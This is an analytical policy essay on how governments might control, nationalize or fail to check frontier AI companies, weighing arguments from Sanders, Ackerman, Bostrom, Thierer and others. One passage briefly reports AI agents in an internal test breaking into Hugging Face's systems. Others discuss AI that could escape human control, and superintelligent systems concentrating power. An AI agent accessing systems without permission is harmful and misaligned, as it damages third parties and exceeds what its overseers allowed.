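Officials may be able to get much of what they want without taking formal action. Suppose that two of them visit the head of each leading AI company and say that their superiors would like to follow its progress. They add that the visit is unofficial and that they hope it stays that way, because involving Congress or the president would be a circus. The executives know that the laws on exporting military technology are broad, and that a security dispute could hurt the company more than cooperation would, so they cooperate. As the models improve, the officials ask for more.

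This requires a few people in the security agencies to take AI seriously before politicians do, which is plausible because their job is to think about the balance of power. Congress would not have to act, and the government would not have to prove in court that a model counts as military technology. Dealing with the state informally would also spare the companies' executives a public fight, at least for a while.

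Some of this already seems to be happening. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches, whether or not any rule requires it. Michael's threat to use export controls against uncooperative companies fits the same pattern, except that he made it publicly, in an interview.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence against the idea that informal pressure is enough to control AI companies. Anthropic insisted on limits to military use, and the Pentagon escalated to a formal supply-chain designation. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), this label would have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia, among others, to cut their business ties with the company. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way. The strength of informal pressure therefore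 depends on the formal power behind it, and a company that thinks it can win a lawsuit has less reason to yield.

Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether informal control exists, because an executive who quietly gives in to officials leaves no record. In 2024 OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, on its board. Government influence could explain the appointment, but so could the company wanting a security expert, and the appointment fits both explanations equally well. The view that governments will control AI companies informally may well be right, but its supporters cannot count the absence of public orders as evidence for it, because such orders would also be absent if governments had no control.

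### Hammond's degrees of nationalization

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, distinguishes between buying a company, taking part of its profits and steering it from outside. Ufberg reported his views in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, published in the business magazine Fast Company in June 2026, just after Sanders announced his bill and Trump ordered the voluntary review of new models.

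Hammond finds it implausible that the government would buy the leading AI companies outright, because they are too expensive and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He is more sympathetic to nationalizing part of the financial gains, for instance through a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest in shares on the public's behalf. Without such a measure, if a few companies automated much of the economy, their owners would collect most of the gains. He does not endorse the terms of Sanders's bill.

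He considers indirect control much more likely than a takeover. The government can use procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House, all of which are cheaper and easier.

Hammond treats money and control as separate goals, which weakens the idea that a public stake is a step toward running the companies. A stake with voting rights would still be such a step.

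### A private company that needs permission

Northfield is an invented company that private investors own entirely. It earns $20 billion a year, 40% of it from customers abroad, and 30% of its researchers are foreign citizens. A new law requires Northfield to get a federal office's approval for each large customer, AI chip purchase and foreign employee. The government owns no shares and appoints no directors.

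The office's power over customers gives it discretion over at least the $8 billion of foreign revenue. Arms manufacturers face similar export rules and remain private companies. For an AI company, though, the effects can spread to domestic customers. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings, so an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. Northfield could lose American sales in the same way.

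The power over chips goes further, because Northfield cannot train a larger model without more of them. The office now influences what the company builds as well as where it sells. Its power over foreign staff covers nearly a third of the research team, and a delay in renewing their permits could set a project back by months.

This is soft nationalization, since the state can block what the company builds and sells, but it is not yet nationalization in all but name. Drug companies also need official approval before they can sell a product, and most people would call them private. The regulator judges the products they choose to develop and doesn't tell them which diseases to work on. Charles Jennings, an AI strategist whom Ufberg also interviewed, wants a system like that for frontier AI, in which companies keep their technology and must persuade experts that it is safe.

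Northfield's position changes if the office begins to demand concessions in return for approvals. Suppose it holds up a chip purchase until Northfield agrees to build a hacking tool for the military and to drop a contract term that forbids mass surveillance. The office has no legal authority to demand either. But Northfield needs dozens of approvals a year and could not survive if the office refused them all, so it would probably agree.

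Northfield effectively becomes a state company when officials choose what it builds, it cannot refuse and stay in business, and no court will overrule the officials in time to matter. The number of approvals it needs matters less than whether it can refuse. If a court could force the office to decide on published grounds within 30 days, Northfield would be a heavily regulated private company. If it could survive on its American customers and the chips it already had, it could refuse the demands and accept slower growth.

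Even then, the owners would keep the profits and bear the losses. They could sell their shares, and the office could not force them to invest more. Control without ownership therefore works best while the company is profitable. If the officials' demands made Northfield a bad investment, the state would have to relax them or pay for the next model itself, which would bring it close to owning the company.

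### Observations that would separate the two forecasts

Much of what happened in 2026 fits both Aschenbrenner's forecast and the soft nationalization forecast. Both imply more official testing, more military contracts and tighter rules on foreign access. Another voluntary agreement or export order would add little evidence either way.

Forced cooperation between competitors would be much more informative. If the government made OpenAI and Anthropic pool their chips and researchers to train one model, the central claim of the soft view would be wrong, even if private investors still owned both companies. A large appropriation for a government training cluster would also favor the takeover forecast if the government chose what to train on it, but not if the cluster rented computing power to competing companies.

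The location of the model weights is another sign of how much control a government has. A government can set security standards for a company's own servers and still leave the company in control. Moving the only complete copy of the weights to a government site and requiring the company to get permission to use it would come close to a takeover, regardless of legal ownership.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% equity stake, according to Kalash. If that stake were nonvoting, it would confirm Hammond's point about sharing the gains but wouldn't support either forecast about control. A majority of the votes would be evidence about control, especially if officials used it to choose the chief executive.

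The best test would be a failure of the milder controls. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. If Chinese spies stole a model's weights despite government-required security, the soft view predicts stricter vetting and perhaps more officials in the labs, while the takeover view predicts that the government would move the work to a secure site under its own command.

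Neither forecast is easy to refute, since Cheng and Katzke allow for full nationalization as a last resort and Aschenbrenner allows for private owners. They differ on what a government does when it is badly frightened and its existing rules have just failed. The June order does not show which is right, because it responded to a disputed flaw in one company's safeguards and lasted 18 days.

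## The view that governments will act too late or back the companies

The takeover and soft nationalization forecasts both assume that officials will notice a jump in time and want to use their power over the companies. People who reject one or both assumptions expect a jump to leave private power unchecked because officials will learn of it late, write rules slowly, depend on the companies or take their side. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires several claims to be true at about the same time, whereas any one of these obstacles could delay a government. A delay would be enough if the leading company became too powerful to check in the meantime.

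### Models that only the company uses

Companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for several models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic also appears to have used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

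A delay of a few weeks would matter little if progress stayed steady, but the decisive jump may be a model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made a company's researchers ten times as fast, six weeks of internal use would produce sixty weeks of progress at the old pace, and officials who first saw the model at its release would be more than a year behind. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and a shortage of computing power could keep the speedup much smaller.

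Some researchers expect companies to hold such models back for longer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that computing power used to serve customers cannot go to research. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how many hold a given view.

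The gap between what AI companies know and what outsiders know is currently fairly small. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders guess that an insider's private knowledge is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish testing them. Buck and Anders expect this to reverse if one company pulls far ahead because its models are speeding up its research. That company could keep its best model to itself, leaving outsiders least informed at the most important time.

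Existing laws give governments little view of AI models used only inside companies. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these models don't generate the user reports, press coverage and tests by rivals that models on the market do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use, but the companies write the risk summaries and officials have no independent way to check them. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they could enforce the rules only after the company had released the system externally.

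The voluntary review that Trump ordered on June 2 helps only if a company releases its model fairly soon. Under a 30-day review, officials could have seen Mythos Preview on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff first had it. With GPT-4 they would have waited about five months, and they would never see a model the company decided not to release. A company could tell officials earlier. The researchers interviewed generally took "internal" to mean withheld from the public, which leaves room for government access.

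### Laws and model releases

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a personal newsletter, counts the days between model releases. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. Many releases are small updates, so these averages probably overstate how often real advances arrive. But a larger step also came quickly in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and 66 days later the Commerce Department was already restricting a newer model, Mythos 5.

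Legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. In the United States, lawmakers introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the same day SB 53 became law in California. Fourteen months later, Congress still had not passed a binding law on frontier AI.

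Even a law in force can lag behind the models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for reports on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic used Mythos Preview privately for six weeks, a period that could fall entirely between two reports. Kwon and Casper add that companies can keep adjusting an internal model, but the laws do not define which changes require a new disclosure.

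Governments could in principle write the rules before the jump, for example by setting a "red line", a level of capability that triggers a strong response. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether this would work. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it is meant to capture, and a vague one is hard to enforce. One participant thought that a red line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Several preferred mandatory reporting, which commits officials to less in advance but still leaves them to decide what to do.

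The argument that governments will act too late is much stronger for legislation than for executive action. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump's June 2 order, and the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in about two months. An executive that already has a legal power can use it within days. But such powers may be badly suited to AI. For example, an order about foreign customers cut off everyone's access to two models.

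### What the state needs from the companies

A government that relies on a company's models harms itself if it shuts them down, which gives some officials a reason to argue for restraint when others want to act. But dependence does not rule out coercion. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and a few months later the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model.

The state also needs the companies' staff, because officials cannot judge a model without people who understand it, and many of those people work for the developers. The forecasters and policy experts at the 2024 workshop named the government's lack of expertise as an obstacle to running its own project. The same shortage would make it harder to supervise a private one. A regulator that borrows the companies' engineers or relies on their tests may come to see the risks much as the companies do.

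Tax revenue is a weaker reason to expect governments to defer to AI companies, because a regulated company still pays taxes. Governments regulate banks and drug companies, whose taxes they also need. The industry's capital spending is probably a stronger reason. An order that stopped much of this spending would hurt builders, chipmakers and shareholders, and voters might blame the president.

Fear of China may matter more than any of these. Burg and Jekielek report in The Epoch Times that Trump argues the government cannot "stifle growth" or China will take the lead. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the resulting policy: executive orders to limit state regulation, and voluntary screening of new models by intelligence agencies instead of an industry-wide mandate. This is the best evidence for the dependence argument because the president's policy matches his stated reason.

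Yet fear of China also leads governments to control AI companies. It was part of Cheng and Katzke's case for soft nationalization, and the June order restricted foreigners' access. A government worried about China may well restrict who can use American models without limiting how fast the companies build them. That would give officials some control over sales but do little to check the companies' power at home.

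How much of its lead the US would lose in a slowdown depends on how Chinese companies make progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A lead that short looks easy to lose, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that American progress drives much of China's, so a slowdown by the American leaders would also delay China. Buck and Anders lend some support to this argument, saying that developers probably trained open-weight models partly on the output of stronger models. If he is right, a pause would shrink the American lead less than Trump assumes.

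### Lobbying, elections and shares

AI companies now spend record sums on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Their first-half totals were $3.53 million and $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) also cites a watchdog group's higher total of $7.5 million for the three, and attributes the difference to the accounting rules the companies use.

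These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared spending does not prove that lobbying changed any decision. The companies' requests are more informative than the amounts they spend. Amba Kak, of the AI Now research institute, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning an industrial policy that supports the industry as about deterring regulation. If she is right, the companies want the government involved as a sponsor.

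Election spending was much larger, and it went to both sides. Most of the AI money in the November midterms came from two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

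| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

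The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in a Democratic primary in New York, where an affiliate spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. A group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, but he lost 39% to 35%. The fight also hurt the winning side, as Brockman abandoned a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

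AI money pays for both sides of the argument over regulation, so even the campaign for stricter rules depends on a company, Anthropic, that those rules would govern. Anthropic could sincerely want safety laws and still prefer ones that leave it in charge of its own models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, but he was wrong, according to the midterm figures.

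Money is also more effective at blocking bills than at passing them, because a bill must get through every stage and a single filibuster or veto can stop it. But politicians also have to face voters, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will do more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

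Public ownership could give the government its own reason to protect the companies. If it owned 5% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion. The officials who arranged the deal would look foolish and might be tempted to delay the order or impose it only on competitors. The Cato Institute counts 40 equity deals that the Trump administration has announced or completed in various industries. It also quotes Democratic lawmakers who warn that ownership gives the selected companies an advantage.

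By contrast, Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the government's growing stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage to regulate the industry. Both effects are possible, and Farrar's is more likely if the stakes carry votes or a veto.

On October 29 House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Nobody had formally proposed a bailout, so the resolution is evidence that some members of Congress worry about one, but not that one was planned.

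### Kokotajlo's warning

Kokotajlo explains why a late response might be useless. In an interview that aired on September 24, he said that "whoever controls this army of superintelligences would be able to control the country", meaning many copies of a superintelligent system that all obey the same few people. In a September 8 post, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he called this "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

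A company that defies the government ordinarily loses, because the government has the courts, the police and the army. Kokotajlo's warning implies that this advantage could disappear. A company with such systems might outmaneuver officials in court, in politics and in cyberspace, and they might need the company's help to understand what it was doing. If the government had not intervened by then, it might no longer be able to.

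The warning holds only if someone builds superintelligence and the systems obey their owners, and both are uncertain. Kokotajlo himself doubts that companies can control such systems. If they cannot, the immediate danger would come from the systems. The warning also assumes that one company gets far enough ahead that rivals cannot use similar systems against it. Epoch AI's four-month gap suggests that a lead may be brief, though a company that kept its best model private would give rivals less to copy.

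Rather than nationalize the industry, Kokotajlo would require the leading companies to slow down and move resources from autonomous AI development to customers and medical research. He says nationalization would shift the power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too".

### Leaks, announcements and accidents

AI companies have trouble keeping secrets because researchers often change jobs and talk to friends at rival companies. Buck and Anders say they hear a good deal about one company from people at another. On September 8 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. He was criticizing the companies' general aim, though, and revealing a particular hidden model is much riskier. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such protection.

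Companies also have strong reasons to announce their advances. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to show investors growth. In November, Common Dreams reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with help from the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof, but the claim was public within days. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Members of Congress responded with new calls for a ban or a pause.

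Such announcements weaken the argument from invisibility more than they weaken the other arguments. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. A company can warn everyone about the technology and still oppose any rule that would limit its own work. Companies also tend to announce impressive results, and an investor may never hear about a model that mostly helps the company's own engineers.

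A harmful incident can push officials to act sooner. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, and outsiders learned of it because the agents broke into another company's systems. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission later demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. A nonprofit also sued OpenAI on September 29 to stop its models from accessing other people's systems without permission. But the White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord.

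Incidents therefore give good reason to doubt that governments will do nothing, but officials may still not act on the most dangerous advance. The Hugging Face attack had a victim who could complain, whereas a model that made one company's research ten times as fast might harm nobody outside the company for months, and the Federal Trade Commission would have no complaint to investigate.

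## Whether frontier AI should be publicly owned

Supporters of public ownership of frontier AI companies make three arguments. The security argument is that a weapon should not be private property. The distribution argument is that the public should share the money AI makes, and the safety argument is that a single owner could end the race between companies. These arguments lead to different policies, and only the most radical form of the security argument requires the state to own and run whole companies.

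| Argument | What the state would need | Level of intervention it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Custody of the most dangerous models and a say over who uses them | Release restrictions or compelled production, and full nationalization if companies cannot keep the models safe |
| Distribution | A claim on the companies' value, through shares or taxes | An equity stake, with or without votes |
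| Safety | A single developer with a lead long enough to let it stop | A centralized project, under public or private owners |

### A weapon in private hands

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) reprints and defends the October column in which he called AI a weapon of mass destruction. He also thinks the present owners are untrustworthy. Among his examples is a draft bill that Anthropic supports. On his reading, it would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Other laws would still apply to harms below that threshold, but it is fair to object that a company is helping to set the limits for its own product.

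Ackerman wants the state to take the companies without paying for them. Some readers had mistaken his column for a bailout proposal, and one pointed out that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. He answered that the owners "should get nothing", and he named the Defense Production Act as the way to seize the companies.

The main objection is that a state can control a weapon without owning the company that makes it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes how this works for Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other listed arms manufacturers. The government is their main customer, issues security clearances, limits what they can share with foreigners and places its own staff in their plants. Ackerman's side can reply that an AI company earns most of its money elsewhere, so it can refuse the Pentagon's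 terms, as Anthropic did. That is a good reason to give the state stronger legal powers over military and other dangerous uses, but it doesn't show that the state needs to own the rest of the business.

Ackerman would probably consider such powers insufficient, because he sees the question as one of sovereignty. Whether unelected people should own something this powerful, even under strict rules, is a dispute about values.

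Whether AI is a weapon of mass destruction is a factual question, and Ackerman is less certain of the answer than his headline suggests. He writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and that it may be both. If it is mostly fraud, the weapon argument fails. His plan also conflicts with his complaint that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so a seizure would put the models under the security state's control.

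### A share of the gains

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders bases the distribution argument on what AI models learned from. They learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, and the companies took most of this work without permission or payment. He concludes that AI is built on a public resource more valuable than oil. Norway and Alaska put their oil revenue into public funds, and he wants the same for AI.

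Under the bill Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business so that the public got a stake in that part (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to Newsday (2026), the tax would apply to any AI company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales, including companies that reach it later.

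The fund would initially pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

The distribution argument supports only part of this bill, because nonvoting shares would pay the same dividend. Sanders justifies the voting rights separately, on the democratic ground that the public should be able to block decisions that hurt it. The government would also need a legal way to take the stock, and the bill's cost would depend heavily on whether courts ordered compensation for the owners.

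An essay in Reason rejects the premise that contributing to AI gives the public a right to own it, arguing that "influence does not create ownership" and that every new technology borrows from old ones. Sanders can answer that the companies copied particular people's work, which is a stronger claim than influence. But that would be a reason to compensate those writers and artists, and it doesn't obviously entitle everyone else to half the company. His argument that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity would also give people in Nigeria and Brazil a claim, yet the fund would pay only Americans. Data on AI profits would not settle these disputes, because they are about values.

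A more practical problem is that any government stake creates a conflict of interest, which would be far larger if the public owned half the industry. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but warn that public ownership would give officials a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into unsuitable uses. They argue that Norway's oil holdings have not made oil companies greener and have held back the government's own climate policy. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

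Sanders's commission would partly address this, because under the bill its members would have to act in the public interest, whereas an ordinary fund manager has to maximize returns. But the commission would also be responsible for the dividend, and voters would notice if a safety measure made it smaller. Schneier and his co-author would rather raise the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on the energy that data centers use. A tax would not put the government on company boards, but it would still give officials some interest in the industry's growth. Congress can repeal a tax more easily than it can return half of a company, so supporters of the fund might think the stock is worth the conflict of interest.

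Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* objects that AI was neither disrupting the labor market nor speeding up productivity growth when Sanders made his proposal in June. Better data could settle whether that is true, but the answer would matter less to Sanders than it seems, because he also wants to prevent a few owners from collecting future gains, and a fund is easier to set up before those gains arrive.

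Supporters also have to say who bears the losses. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the loss if their value fell. This is true in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares, but the dividend would still shrink. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp of Palantir argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to favor government intervention because the state could take over legal liabilities such as copyright claims and steady their finances. If he is right, a public stake that came with those liabilities could cost taxpayers money.

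### One owner instead of a race

A company that finds a danger in its newest model may want to pause and fix it, but a competitor could overtake it in the meantime. Bostrom describes, without endorsing, an argument for having a single developer. If advanced AI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point to test more safeguards, which is safe only if it is well ahead. A state that owned all the leading companies could pause them together. Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, although he thought this unlikely on the current path.

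To end the race this way, the government would have to merge or close every other American frontier lab and prevent new ones from starting. It would also need a lead over foreign developers, which it could not create by buying American companies.

But a single developer doesn't have to be publicly owned. Bostrom points out that the government could license one company and forbid all others, or force companies to merge, and leave the remaining company privately owned. A rule that applied to every company, such as Amodei's proposed pause, would also let them stop without falling behind one another.

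Supporters of public ownership can reply that even a private monopolist would have investors who lose money during every month of delay. Their best point is probably that officials would have to detect companies that broke a common rule, whereas a public owner could look inside its own lab. But governments also have deadlines, such as elections, and a single national project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

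This dispute is mostly about facts. Companies sometimes slow down while competing, as Anthropic says it did for six weeks. No one knows whether a company or a government would stop for a year.

### Thierer's case against political control

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June, opposes public ownership in every form, including small equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, and directs his objections at both parties. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) similarly criticizes Republicans for supporting federal stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

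Thierer's first concern is innovation. Nobody knows in advance which AI designs and products will succeed, so he wants many companies to try different ones and let customers choose. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Officials who co-owned the industry would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and he expects them to protect the companies they already know. He quotes Alfred Kahn, an economist who found that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Under President Carter, Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers.

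Thierer's other main concern is political control. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With a similar stake in an AI company, officials could influence its models' output on politics. Thierer notes that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the war with Iran.

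That example partly weakens his argument, because Carr threatened private broadcasters and needed no shares to do it. Thierer would reply that a stake gives officials more ways to apply pressure, and that several independent models are harder to control than one. He is right about both, but the second point counts most strongly against a centralized project and less against a small nonvoting stake that leaves the companies competing.

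His account of innovation also fits the early internet better than frontier AI, where a newcomer with a good idea needs a giant technology company or a very rich investor to supply the computing power. But competition among a few giant companies can still produce new ideas, and supporters of nationalization have not shown that officials would do better. Direct evidence is scarce either way, since Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by a national government when he wrote in 2025.

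Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. Taxes would address much of the distribution argument. General rules would do less to address the safety argument unless they were strict enough to make every developer stop, and rules that strict would give officials much of the control he opposes. The case for public ownership also depends on the factual questions of how likely a catastrophe is and whether a state-owned lab would innovate less, and on the value question of how much economic growth and freedom of expression people would give up for protection against a catastrophe.

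### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom's alternative keeps AGI development in private companies and lets investors worldwide buy shares in them. In his "open global investment" model, the host government sets safety rules and can block dangerous products, but promises not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. The model can work with one leading company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them.

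Bostrom illustrates the idea with AGI Corp, an imaginary publicly traded American company. Individuals, sovereign wealth funds and even rival governments buy its shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Some shares carry one vote, others ten or a thousand, and the company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If the US government wants a single developer, it can subsidize AGI Corp and hold back the company's competitors. AGI Corp also places some data centers abroad, which makes it harder to seize. Bostrom also suggests remote switches that would let, for example, two-thirds of a group of countries halt the American data centers if the US government broke its promises.

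The model relies on shareholders' self-interest. Rich and powerful people who own shares have a reason to oppose confiscation. Foreign governments that own shares would profit from American success, so they might have somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Bostrom admits that rivals such as China would probably still build their own AI.

He compares the model with a nationalized "Manhattan project" on several criteria:

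- whether current companies, staff and investors would accept it;
- how widely it would spread profits and influence;
- how much government money it would need;
- how far it would reduce the risk of extreme concentrations of power;
- whether it would ease the international race;
- how easily the government could adjust its involvement.

Bostrom thinks open investment does better on all of these, though he doesn't claim to have made a full comparison. For profits and influence, he compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a share *p* of the world's people split something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned only by Americans would score about 0.96, even if they all had equal stakes. Bostrom estimates that global stock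 ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which makes open investment slightly less unequal.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that influence is distributed in the same way as money. If founders held 1% of AGI Corp's shares, with a thousand votes per share, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would control about 91% of the votes. The result also depends on counting the whole world. Within the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, so most Americans would have a larger share of a truly public project than of AGI Corp. Much of the comparison therefore depends on whether a government should count foreigners equally, which is a question of values.

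Another objection is that the US government might not keep its promises. If it believed superintelligence would decide the country's fate, it could break a treaty or pressure shareholders, and foreign investors would know that. Bostrom proposes combining many obstacles so that seizure would be expensive and would anger influential owners. But some of these obstacles conflict with the security argument. Storing copies of model weights abroad gives spies more places to steal them, and no security agency would welcome a switch in foreign hands that could turn off American data centers. Stronger protections for investors therefore make a worried government less likely to accept his proposal.

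Bostrom tentatively judges the model "very imperfect" but relatively attractive, especially if AGI arrives soon, because it uses existing company law and would not need a new institution. As of June 2025 he thought the situation already came close to it, so his practical advice is largely to resist nationalization. If AI advanced faster than regulators could write rules, he would consider much more state involvement, such as placing officials inside the company or forming a public-private partnership, and he accepts that this could become a kind of soft nationalization. He disagrees with nationalizers mainly over who owns the company and whether foreigners can take part.

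### A partnership with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a compromise between an American state project and private development. The United States, allied democracies and leading AI and chip companies would jointly fund one very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it. His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter program, which has a private lead contractor. Allied governments share the costs and get access in proportion to their contributions.

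Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | One country alone | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate. They do not weight the properties by importance. Someone who cares most about theft would prefer a national project, and someone who thinks AGI is two years away might care mostly about feasibility.

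The partners would first agree to build a pilot cluster. They would have to wait for the next generation of chips because other buyers would already have ordered the current one. If the pilot succeeded, the members would invest more. Eventually the remaining private and national projects would join, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership. The partnership would then be a centralized project, even if companies still owned much of it.

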